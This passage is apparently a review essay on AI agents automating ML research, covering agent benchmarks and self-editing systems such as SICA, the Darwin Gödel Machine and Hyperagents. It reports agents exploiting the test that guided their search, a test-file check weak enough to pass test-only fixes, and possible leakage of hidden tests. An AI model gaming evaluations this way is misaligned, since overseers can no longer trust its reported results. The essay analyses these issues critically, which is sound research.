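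η² measures the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between architectures, not the share of the improvement, and it depends heavily on which architectures the agents tried. Suppose half of all experiments use an architecture that averages 0.9, half use one that averages 0.5, and hyperparameters spread the results within each group with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between the groups is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.05² = 0.0025, so η² = 0.04 / 0.0425, or 94 percent. If the weaker architecture averaged 0.85 instead, the variance between the groups would be 0.025² = 0.000625 and η² would be 20 percent. Tuning improves the better architecture by the same amount in both cases.

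Li's data resemble the first case. The best result with DINOv3-B, a backbone that processes single images, was 0.556, hardly better than guessing. The best with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, was 0.9245. When Li took ten experiments from each group, so that popular combinations no longer dominated, η² fell to 0.50. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 percent of the variation. The main discovery was therefore that features from a video model suit a video task. This is useful to know, but it reflects what the backbone learned in pretraining as much as its structure.

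All the groups came from a menu that a person had written, so choosing between them was tuning relative to that menu, as in Auto-WEKA. The agents also proposed at least one design that was not on the original menu, which joined the outputs of three backbones into a single input. They tried more than fifty versions of it, and the best had an AP of 0.9010 and came tenth.

The 94 percent figure is also based on only 838 of the 10,469 experiments. Just 1,337 have fully usable configuration records, and 838 of those came after the last bug fix. A second collision dataset gave a figure of 75 percent, but from only 31 random configurations spread over several combinations of backbone and encoder, so chance can explain a good part of the variation. No agent chose those configurations, so they are not evidence of what agents search for.

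### Bugs and two best scores

Much of the progress over the full 27 days came from repairing the program. For weeks, the code ignored the agents' choice of loss function and used average pooling regardless of the pooling they chose. It also loaded the wrong data split when it evaluated 8,730 experiments, and it ran the model differently in evaluation than in training. People found and fixed these faults over three days, during which the best AP rose from 0.848 to 0.925. Part of that rise reflects a corrected measurement. But fixing the pooling step was a structural modification in the strict sense, because no setting could have made the old program use attention pooling. The agents had been tuning options that had no effect, and they could not tell this from what they saw of the experiments.

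Li gives the best AP as 0.9245, but also says that the agents reached 0.985 within fifty experiments. Both numbers come from after the last fix, so they cannot be the same measurement. Li does not explain the discrepancy, but most likely 0.9245 is a score on test clips and 0.985 a score on the validation clips that guided the search. The system evaluated each experiment on both sets, and Li says in describing the set-up that the top configurations will be reported with test scores, although the list of top results is captioned as validation. Picking the best of several thousand results on at most 177 validation clips would inflate the winning score, and the rankings on validation and test clips agreed only partly, with a correlation of 0.71.

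On this reading, 0.9245 is the better estimate of how good the best model is. Li uses the higher numbers to compare search methods. After fifty experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. The comparison also favours the agents because the count starts after the last bug fix. By then they had seen thousands of results and had been using V-JEPA 2 for more than a week, while random search started with no information. The best configurations from random search also all used V-JEPA 2.

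### A new structure at old settings

A structural change and its settings are hard to judge separately. Write L(a, h) for the error of architecture a with hyperparameters h. The fair way to compare an old architecture with a new one is to give each its own best settings:

fair gain = min L(old, h) − min L(new, h), with each minimum taken over h

Most searches measure something else. They tune the old architecture, keep its best settings h\*, and test the new architecture with them:

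measured gain = L(old, h\*) − L(new, h\*)

The new architecture can't do better at h\* than at its own best settings, so the measured gain is never larger than the fair gain. Suppose the old network has an error of 1.00 at its best learning rate, 0.04. The new one would have an error of 0.99 at a rate of 0.01, but its error at 0.04 is 1.03. A keep-or-revert search tries it at 0.04 and rejects it because the error rises. A human researcher might try a few other learning rates first. An agent that makes one change per experiment, as Wijaya's prompt required, would find the improvement only by luck. This bias against new architectures probably grows during a search, because each round of tuning fits the settings more closely to the current architecture.

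The opposite error is at least as common in published research. Researchers spend weeks tuning a new component, then compare it with an old design at its default settings h₀. The measured gain then includes L(old, h₀) − min L(old, h), the improvement they could have had by tuning the old design.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) showed how large this error can be. Newer designs had apparently overtaken the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. They included recurrent highway networks and NAS, a design found by automated architecture search. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same automatic tuner and the same number of parameters. The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the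 model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result | After the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by more than ten points, about twice its earlier distance from the leader, and moved it from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new random numbers and judged that a difference of 1.0 was reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS was probably real. On Wikitext-2, a second collection, the lead was 3.9, perhaps because the automated search had fitted NAS to the Penn Treebank. The control took a lot of computation, since a typical run of the tuner needed about 1,500 trials even with only six or seven settings. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the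 inventors of the highway network had already tuned it well.

Two years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar applied a similar check to architecture search itself in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They found that random search over the same search spaces was competitive with the leading methods of the time, including DARTS. Much of what those methods achieved came from the search spaces that people had designed for them.

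The same problem affects current work on language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimizers whose inventors said they trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Replacing the optimizer is a structural change to a script that offers only AdamW. But many of these claims relied on a comparison with AdamW under the same old recipe. When Wen and colleagues corrected only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as the inventors had claimed for the new optimizers.

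Giving two optimizers the same settings can make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues instead tuned eleven optimizers separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the process until no change improved the results. After that, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones multiply the gradient by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

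Even that decline might be partly due to tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the advantage persists in larger models if the settings are adjusted correctly for model size, and that performance deteriorates quickly if they aren't. Careful groups can also rank the same few algorithms in opposite orders. In another benchmark from the same period, variants of AdamW beat Muon, one of the matrix-based optimizers, contrary to the results of Wen and colleagues. They attribute the disagreement mainly to that benchmark's smaller batches, and note that some of its learning rates were carried over from smaller models without retuning.

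### Why the 2026 studies disagree

None of the three studies tuned each new structure separately. Wijaya's random architectures ran at default settings, so the 76 percent they achieved on English text may be too low. In Li's experiment, more than half of all experiments used the winner, V-JEPA 2, and automatic sweeps tried extra hyperparameters around promising configurations, so its best score had more chances to be high. Its lead over the weakest backbone is much too big for this to explain, but smaller gaps are less certain. In the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, the code-editing agent had 24 hours to find new structures and retune them, while TPE spent the same amount of time entirely on fourteen settings.

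The studies also had different starting points, and a worse initial structure leaves more to gain from structural changes. Ferreira and colleagues ran the script on an H200, which is closely related to the processor Karpathy wrote it for, so the architecture already suited the hardware. Wijaya started from a version cut down for a slower card. Li had no standard starting point, and the agents spent their first ten days on backbones made for still images.

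The largest difference, however, is in what counts as tuning. If tuning means choosing from any list of options written in advance, the three results are compatible. Under that definition, Li measured the effect of choosing well from such a list, and at least three-quarters of Wijaya's gain on English text could be had the same way. TPE would also be expected to tie with the code editors, since its list included depth and the attention pattern. If depth and attention pattern count as architecture instead, then TPE was doing architecture search and did it as well as Claude.

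On either definition, the studies offer little evidence that agents gained much from structures that nobody had listed for them. In Wijaya's English searches, such structures and ordinary tuning together produced a gain of 0.0073. In Li's campaign, the best such structure ranked tenth. Ferreira and colleagues found no benefit from letting agents write their own. These studies used small models, short training runs and agents from the first half of 2026, and the retuning problem would have hidden some good ideas. Human researchers have found new structures that still help in a fair test, but the gains to expect may be modest. Matrix-based optimizers, for example, train a model with 1.2 billion parameters about 10 percent faster when both they and the baseline are carefully tuned.

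## What agents change when they may edit anything

New structures may have contributed little in those studies partly because agents seldom try them. An agent allowed to edit a whole program can still spend its time on learning rates and batch sizes. Chi and colleagues measured how often this happens in AI4AI-Bench. They gave agents ten research repositories, asked them to improve the training algorithm in each, and classified the agents' changes.

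### Ten repositories and a hidden test

Each repository trains or modifies a model in a different way. One fine-tunes a small language model on programming problems, and another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model the puzzle game Sokoban. Two others do no training in their original form. One averages the weights of 72 image classifiers, and the other prunes a language model, deleting about 70 percent of its weights while trying to damage the model as little as possible.

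The agent has four hours on one B300 graphics processor. It may edit anything except the final evaluation, run its own experiments, and check the results as often as it likes with a proxy test that takes little compute. When the time is up, only the edited source code is kept. A clean copy of the system runs this code from the start for up to twelve hours, and a fixed evaluator that the agent could never use scores the resulting model. If the run saves several versions of the model, the evaluator scores the last three and the best score counts. The original code goes through the same procedure.

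The ten tasks have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert every result to one scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the model from the original code scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original) / (distance from the original to perfection)

The pruning task measures perplexity, which must be converted to a logarithm before scoring. The original code leaves a perplexity of 53.4 (logarithm 3.98), and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 (logarithm 0). One agent reduced the perplexity to 16.2 (logarithm 2.79). On the logarithmic scale, that closes 1.19 / 3.98, or 30 percent, of the distance between the original code and a perfect predictor, and gives a score of 0.37.

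Chi and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent left the repository worse than it found it or produced no usable model. The gap between these scores and 1 is less meaningful than it looks, because a perfect result is usually impossible, as it is with val_bpb.

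### Changing the run or changing the learning

A language model classified the changes in the edited code into eight families. Four affect how a run goes: how long it trains and how often it saves, the hyperparameters, which saved version is kept, and the number and position of trainable weights. The other four affect how the model learns: the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule and the training data. Submissions matched about three families on average, and any submission with at least one learning edit was placed in the learning group.

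Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out. These averaged 0.126, barely above the original code, while the other 122 averaged 0.226.

Nearly all the submissions (253) changed how long training ran or how results were saved. The instructions required a long training run and a plan for saving checkpoints, so these changes are weak evidence of what agents prefer. Over half the submissions left the learning method unchanged, which is more revealing because the task was to improve the training algorithm. In the Sokoban task, agents were explicitly allowed to replace the original method and to change objectives and reward shaping, among other things.

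Agents changed the learning method more often when they reasoned more. The share of submissions that changed it was 8 percent at the lowest effort setting, 39 and 33 percent at the next two, 49 percent at the fourth, and about 64 percent at the top two. Only the GPT-5.6 models had the lowest setting, and the 8 percent represents two of 25 submissions. As effort increased, those models also ran more tests and edited more code. Their median number of tests in four hours rose from 4 to 16, and their median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246.

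The average score across all systems rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort to 0.196 at the highest. Only a small part of the rise comes from agents that failed to deliver anything at low effort. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the average rises from 0.094 to 0.204 with failed attempts included and from 0.118 to 0.211 without them. Removing the Sokoban task has a much larger effect, as the same models then improve only from 0.097 to 0.153, about half the original gain.

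### From reinforcement learning to imitation

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a board unsolvable. The starting model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 60 of 512 test boards. The repository's code trains it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with. The model plays many boards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. After this training it solved only 87 boards, perhaps because a model that rarely wins has few good games to learn from.

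The most successful agents replaced this method.

1. They wrote a solver, an ordinary program that finds the best solution to a board.
2. They generated a large number of new boards and had the solver label every step with the best move.
3. They fine-tuned the model to predict those moves.
4. One agent then let the trained model play, and added the correct move for every position it reached to the training data. This technique, called DAgger, shows the model how to continue from positions that a perfect player would never get into.

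Five of the 29 combinations of system and effort level reached a score of 1.00, and a sixth reached 0.998. The change is structural, since no choice of learning rate or reward in the repository's settings makes GRPO copy a solver. However, imitation learning and DAgger are established techniques, so the agents' achievement was to see that they applied. The approach also requires a program that can already solve the problem. The new method may not account for the whole gain, because the original code stops after 46 minutes, while a submission could train for twelve hours.

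One agent changed the code for the pruning task just as thoroughly. The original code scores the weights, deletes the least useful and stops. The agent used a different rule for choosing and adjusting the remaining weights, then trained each layer to imitate the corresponding layer of the full model, and finally fine-tuned the whole pruned model to imitate the full one. Perplexity fell from 53.4 to just over 13. The first attempt had scored 572 because a bug overwrote the input to the first layer and the pruning step read signals from the last layer instead, so a search that filtered ideas by their first score would have discarded this one.

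### Does changing the learning method pay?

Stronger systems changed the learning method more often and might have scored higher anyway, so the gap between 0.226 and 0.126 does not show that making an agent change the learning method would improve its score. System strength can't explain the whole gap, because the learning group also did better within four of the five models that Chi and colleagues compared. But one task, Sokoban, accounts for nearly half of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

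Other differences between tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. On the pruning task, 23 of the 29 combinations scored above 0.3, while on five other tasks none scored above 0.18. If agents tend to change the learning method on tasks with more room for improvement, a gap will appear even if those changes work no better than others. Comparing submissions within each task would avoid this problem, but Chi and colleagues report only the pooled averages.

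The scale also favours risky edits. One task trains a reward model, which judges which of two answers is better. The original code gets 74.9 percent right, and guessing would get 50. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing lowers the score by at most 0.1, but raising it to 100 percent adds 0.9, although both are changes of about 25 percentage points. A group of risky edits can therefore have a high average score because of a few big successes, even if many of the edits fail. Knowing how many submissions in each group beat the original code would help.

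The labels are another weakness, since Chi and colleagues do not compare them with human judgments, and some edits, such as reweighting a loss term, could be labeled either way. The finding that many agents leave the learning method alone is therefore better supported than the finding that changing it improves results.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that most of the edits agents proposed were algorithmic. They ran six research agents, all using GPT-5.4, three times on each of 18 machine learning tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or detecting images unlike the training data. Each run had a budget of 100 experiments. A PhD student labelled five randomly chosen experiments from each run, 1,620 in all. For all six agents, changes to the learning recipe were the largest category, ahead of architecture, data, configuration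 and edits that changed nothing meaningful.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues count optimizers, schedules and sampling strategies as algorithmic. Chi and colleagues put learning rates and training length on the run side, and it is unclear where a schedule belongs among their eight families. A new learning-rate schedule is therefore an algorithmic edit under Zou and colleagues' definition, but quite possibly a hyperparameter edit under Chi and colleagues'. Zou and colleagues do not divide the algorithmic category further, so readers can't tell how many of the edits in it are of this kind.

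The two studies also count different things. Zou and colleagues sampled proposals, including those the agent later rejected, whereas Chi and colleagues examined only the final code. If new losses usually fail, they will be rarer in final code than among proposals, which should lower the share that Chi and colleagues found. But a final submission needs only one surviving learning edit to count, which should raise that share.

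The instructions probably explain less. Zou and colleagues told the model that it was an ambitious PhD student, and their sample prompts invited it to propose entirely new algorithms, but Chi and colleagues also asked for a better algorithm. Newer models can't be the reason either, because GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.6. The number of attempts is a more likely cause. An agent with 100 experiments can risk some failures, while the GPT-5.6 agents at the lowest effort typically ran four tests. At the highest effort levels, where agents ran more tests, nearly two-thirds of submissions changed the learning method, so the two benchmarks' results differ mostly for agents that ran few tests.

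The scaffold also affects what an agent changes. The AI Scientist v2, which reserves half of its budget for a stage called creative research, changed the architecture more than the other agents did. The agent modelled on *autoresearch* mostly adjusted the recipe. Yet their average improvements were almost the same, at 0.193 and 0.192 on a scale where 0 is the original code. Zou and colleagues found that the type of edit alone did not predict how well an agent did, which is another reason for caution about the gap in AI4AI-Bench.

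Keep-or-revert search suited some tasks better than others. On the nine tasks where improvements were easiest to find, it had the best average score of the seven agents, 0.349. On the other nine, it came sixth with 0.035. Another of the seven agents, AdaptiveSearch, starts with the same search but changes its method after 50 experiments with almost no progress. It then opens up to three branches. Each branch must begin with a different mechanism, and a change of hyperparameters does not count. AdaptiveSearch scored 0.071 on the harder tasks and 0.345 on the easier ones. This suggests that making a stuck agent try something different can help. But the branches also start from several earlier versions of the code, so the gain may come from keeping more than one candidate.

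### Narrowing over a long run

Agents can also try fewer kinds of changes as a search goes on. *Beneath the Diff* followed loops like *autoresearch* for 500 iterations on four tasks, from training a small language model to editing a program of prompts. The text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but their purposes narrowed. When one-sentence descriptions of each edit were grouped by similarity, the number of groups still receiving new edits fell by 50 to 70 percent.

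*Beneath the Diff* attributes this narrowing to the language model's strong initial preference for optimizer and learning-rate edits, which the keep-or-revert rule then reinforces. By iteration 300, the gains on the test that guided the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on independent tests, so the agent had not simply found the kind of change that works best, and at least some of the favoured edits were exploiting the test.

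The proposed remedy has the model suggest several edits at a time. Each candidate gets a weight of p^(−1/τ), where p is the share of recently accepted edits in its category and τ controls how strongly the method favours rare categories. With τ = 1, a category that makes up 5 percent of recent edits gets ten times the weight of one that makes up 50 percent. The method also rejects near-copies of the last 200 accepted edits, and returns to an earlier version when gains on a second test fall too far behind. Together, these measures reduced the loss of variety by 69 percent, with little or no loss of speed on the main test. A better search procedure therefore seems able to largely correct the habit.

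### Agents with nothing but settings

Caution is easier to study when an agent can only choose values. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a list of allowed settings for each of 30 research repositories. The agent sees the result of the original settings, then chooses new settings five times, each time with the scores and logs of earlier runs. Each run uses about a tenth of the usual training budget. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 matches the result of the original settings and 1 matches a published or documented reference result.

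The official score uses only the fifth choice. Huai and colleagues also report the best of the five, which an engineer would normally keep.

| Method | Fifth choice | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Gemma2-2B | −0.001 | 0.089 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Random search does badly when judged on its fifth choice because it never returns to a good combination. When judged on the best of its five choices, it beats all six open-weight models in the study, and GPT-5.5's lead over it is too small to be reliable. Only Sonnet 4.6 is clearly ahead of the rest. TPE has little chance to learn from only five trials.

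The weaker models seem to lose to random search because they explore too little. On one task, classifying research papers by topic, the original settings gave an accuracy of 83.5 percent. Gemma2-2B submitted those settings five times. Qwen3-32B made one bad change, then found a setting that gave 83.8 percent and repeated it to the end. Sonnet 4.6 also began with a bad change, but then lowered the learning rate and later switched on residual connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, reaching 85.2 percent. Residual connections are part of the architecture, but here they were on the list of settings.

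Repeating settings can be sensible rather than timid, however. Sonnet 4.6 repeated its best settings for the last two choices, which made sense because only the fifth choice counted. Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.0 percent on its first choice, kept experimenting, and finished at 81.0 percent. The prompt for the open-weight models also told them to "be conservative" unless training was clearly stalling or unstable, while the prompt for the commercial models did not. Some of the open-weight models' caution therefore came from this instruction, and running them without it would show how much.

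## How systems edit their own code

The agents in those benchmarks edited training code but left their own scaffolds unchanged. Researchers described self-editing programs long before anyone could build a useful one.

### From proofs to tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite helps. The program starts with axioms describing its own code, its hardware and a measure of utility. A proof searcher then works through possible proofs, and the program makes a change only when it has proved that

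expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The inequality compares switching with waiting, so the machine should reject a small gain if it is likely to find a much larger one soon.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation was not possible until powerful language model agents arrived, and the systems that followed mostly stopped requiring proof that a change helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Even a seemingly useful tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was optimized for a different kind of project. Proving that the tool helps would require a theorem about how a model with billions of weights responds to future bug reports.

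STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced the proof with a score. Its improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is also a program, it can take itself as input:

new improver = improver(improver, meta-utility)

STOP measures an improver by its meta-utility, the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that these tasks were purely algorithmic. One was 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. STOP could not work on arbitrary software projects, such as the scaffold of a modern agent.

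### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns and colleagues built the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which both solves tasks and edits its own code, so it has no separate meta agent. SICA started with tools for opening and overwriting files and for running shell commands. It could delegate parts of a job to sub-agents, and a separate model checked every thirty seconds whether it was stuck or had strayed from the task. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

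1. The current agent works through a set of benchmarks, and the system stores its code and results in an archive.
2. The system picks the agent with the highest utility so far.
3. That agent looks through the archive, identifies an improvement and makes it in its own code.
4. The edited version becomes the current agent, and the loop repeats.

Utility combines three things:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

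The score runs from 0 to 1, and the cost and time per problem count only up to $10 and 300 seconds. Running out of time on a problem halves the agent's utility for that problem. Solving another 10 percent of the problems adds 0.05 to utility, the same as saving $2 or one minute per problem, so SICA can also improve by becoming cheaper or faster.

Over fifteen rounds, SICA's success rate rose from 17 to 53 percent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source Python projects that people have checked for solvability. The run cost about $7,000 in model calls. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and scores went from 47 percent in round 9 to 27 in round 13 and 53 in round 14, so quoting the system's highest score somewhat overstates its performance. But the first four agents average 17.5 percent and the last four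 about 44, so most of the gain looks real. On 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, the first four average 62 percent and the last four 66, a difference that could easily be noise.

SICA also improved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of its sub-agents used o3-mini, a model trained to reason, which scored 87 and 79 percent on the two tests by itself. The whole system averaged 76 percent at the start, and in many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. SICA added components such as a symbolic calculator and a geometry specialist, but Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the cruder ones interrupted the model's own reasoning. As with the short programs in *HERO*, there was probably little left for the scaffold to improve.

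### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always continues from its best agent. This can fail if the best agent is a dead end, or if a useful change lowers the score until a second change complements it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every working agent and can return to any of them. Its first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for shell commands and another that could show, create or overwrite whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the self-edits and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the tasks in Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

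Each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent.

1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted fix and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as an issue, in the form a software engineer would receive.
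3. **Write a patch.** The parent treats the issue as an ordinary coding task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the child.** The child first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then another 50 if it passes. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40 percent of these and ranks among the best two attempts 140 more.
5. **Store it.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

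In step 1, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50 percent, and the second falls with each child an agent has. Suppose agent A scores 50 percent and has four children, while B scores 40 percent, C scores 20 percent, and neither has children. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05. The system therefore picks A about 24 percent of the time, B 65 percent and C 11 percent, whereas a rule that always takes the highest-scoring agent would pick A every time.

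The DGM's best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced by then, solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks, so the DGM had roughly caught up with what human engineers had built on the same model. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks.

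The model that diagnosed failures had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so its suggestions might have put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. Results with another benchmark and another model also suggest that the changes were general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini was only about one point better than the starting agent when either Claude model ran it, so its scaffold seems to have mainly compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

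### What produced the gains

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved. The Polyglot column uses the smaller set of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
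| Always edit the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, every edit that follows a bad one has to build on it. Two of the edits that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, lowered the score, so a rule that rejects any decline would have discarded them.

The third row, the most important for self-improvement, shows a version in which the starting agent writes all the patches, as the fixed meta agent does in ADAS, so better agents never edit anything. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Around three-fifths of the improvement therefore required only a competent programmer to edit an agent many times and a good way of choosing among the results, not a system that edits itself.

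The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence that self-edits help with later self-edits. Further evidence is that 51.3 percent of the full system's new agents on SWE-bench (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent (about 26 of 80) when the starting agent made all the edits.

However, the fixed version cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, so it could have run for about twice as many iterations on the same budget. Its gains levelled off early, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the extra iterations might not have helped much. Chance may also have affected the results, because the reduced versions appear to have run only once each. The full system averaged 40.7 percent over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

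The DGM also depends on the assumption that agents that are better at benchmark tasks are better at editing themselves. This is plausible on SWE-bench, where both jobs involve changing a Python repository with the same tools and the same model. It is less plausible on Polyglot, because the scores measured how well the scaffold worked with o3-mini, while Claude used the same scaffold to make the edits.

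### An inventory of self-edits

Zhang and colleagues published the code changes that led to their best agents. Six edits separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. The table lists all six, plus one from the Polyglot run and two from SICA, sorted by the part of the scaffold they mainly changed.

| System | Edit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Reject a fix that is empty or changes only tests, and try again | Control flow |
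| DGM, SWE-bench | Show selected lines of a file | Tool |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Replace one exact piece of text instead of the whole file | Tool |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Summarize older messages when the conversation gets too long | Memory |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Write up to three fixes, test each and choose the best | Control flow |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Show each new attempt the earlier fixes and their test results | Memory |
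| DGM, Polyglot | Make up to three attempts, run the tests after each and keep the best | Control flow |
| SICA | Edit files by line range or by listing the differences | Tool |
| SICA | Find where a name is defined by parsing the code | Tool |

Four edits changed tools, three changed control flow and two changed memory. Several included some rewording, but none only adjusted a number or reworded a prompt. If the parameters are all the numbers and prompts in the starting agent, all nine edits are structural. No prompt could make the original program accept a new editing command, or summarize a conversation that was already too long for the model to process.

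Some of these edits added less than the label suggests. The DGM's starting agent could already use the shell to view part of a file or replace text, and the shell tool's description included the command for viewing lines 10 to 25. The new tools made these operations easier for the model but did not expand the set of file changes it could make. The control-flow edits added more. The starting code already had functions for restoring a clean copy and for scoring and comparing fixes, but its main routine made a single attempt and did not use them to choose among several.

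These agents edited structure much more readily than those in AI4AI-Bench, more than half of which left the learning method unchanged. This is probably mainly because the starting scaffold was small and had few numbers to adjust, and the diagnosis prompt included an instruction to think about which "feature or tool" to add or improve. That instruction makes a new feature a more obvious response than a change of temperature.

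The new features added new settings. The first edit in the table set a limit of three attempts, and the fifth required three valid fixes, so a single invalid attempt leaves the agent with too few. Raising the limit to five would now count as tuning, though the starting agent had no such setting. None of the later edits changed either number. An ordinary search over the two values might have improved the final agent with little compute, but the DGM has no separate step for tuning the settings that its edits create.

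Both systems also made edits tailored to their benchmarks. Robeyns and colleagues remark that SICA's tool for finding definitions may have exploited the fact that most tasks were in Python. The DGM's first edit identifies a test file mainly by whether its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`. This fits Django and Sphinx, the projects that supplied all the first 60 SWE-bench tasks. It misses many tests in Astropy, which keeps them in folders deeper in the package, so a fix that changed only those tests would pass the check.

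Being on the list doesn't prove that an edit helped, because the DGM keeps any child that still works, and two steps in this ancestry lowered the score. Most of the edits were also standard practice among human engineers by 2025. A year later, Zhang and a partly different team gave their next system a starting tool that could already show selected lines and replace exact text, which are two of the structural discoveries in the table.

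### Making the meta agent editable

The next system, described in *Hyperagents* (first published in March 2026 and revised in November), addresses two limits of the DGM. First, the DGM could not edit the code that decided what to improve. Second, getting better at a task helps an agent edit itself mainly when the task is programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not thereby get better at rewriting its own Python.

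A hyperagent is one program containing both a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent may edit all of it, including itself. The difference from the DGM is easiest to see in the line of the algorithm that creates a child:

DGM: child = parent.modify(parent, instructions from the fixed diagnosis step)

Hyperagent: child = parent.modify(parent, archive)

The hyperagent receives the archive of earlier agents and their results and must decide for itself what to change. The prompt for its first meta agent was a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The first task agent made one call to the model and returned the answer. The selection rule resembles the DGM's, but the midpoint of the curve is the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50 percent.

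On Polyglot, the new system was no better than the DGM. Its median score over five runs rose from 14 to 34 percent on the tasks that guided the search, while the DGM had reached 38 percent. The new system did have an advantage in two other fields, paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. The agents practised on walking forward and were tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations.

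| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with diagnosis step adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent, meta agent never changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
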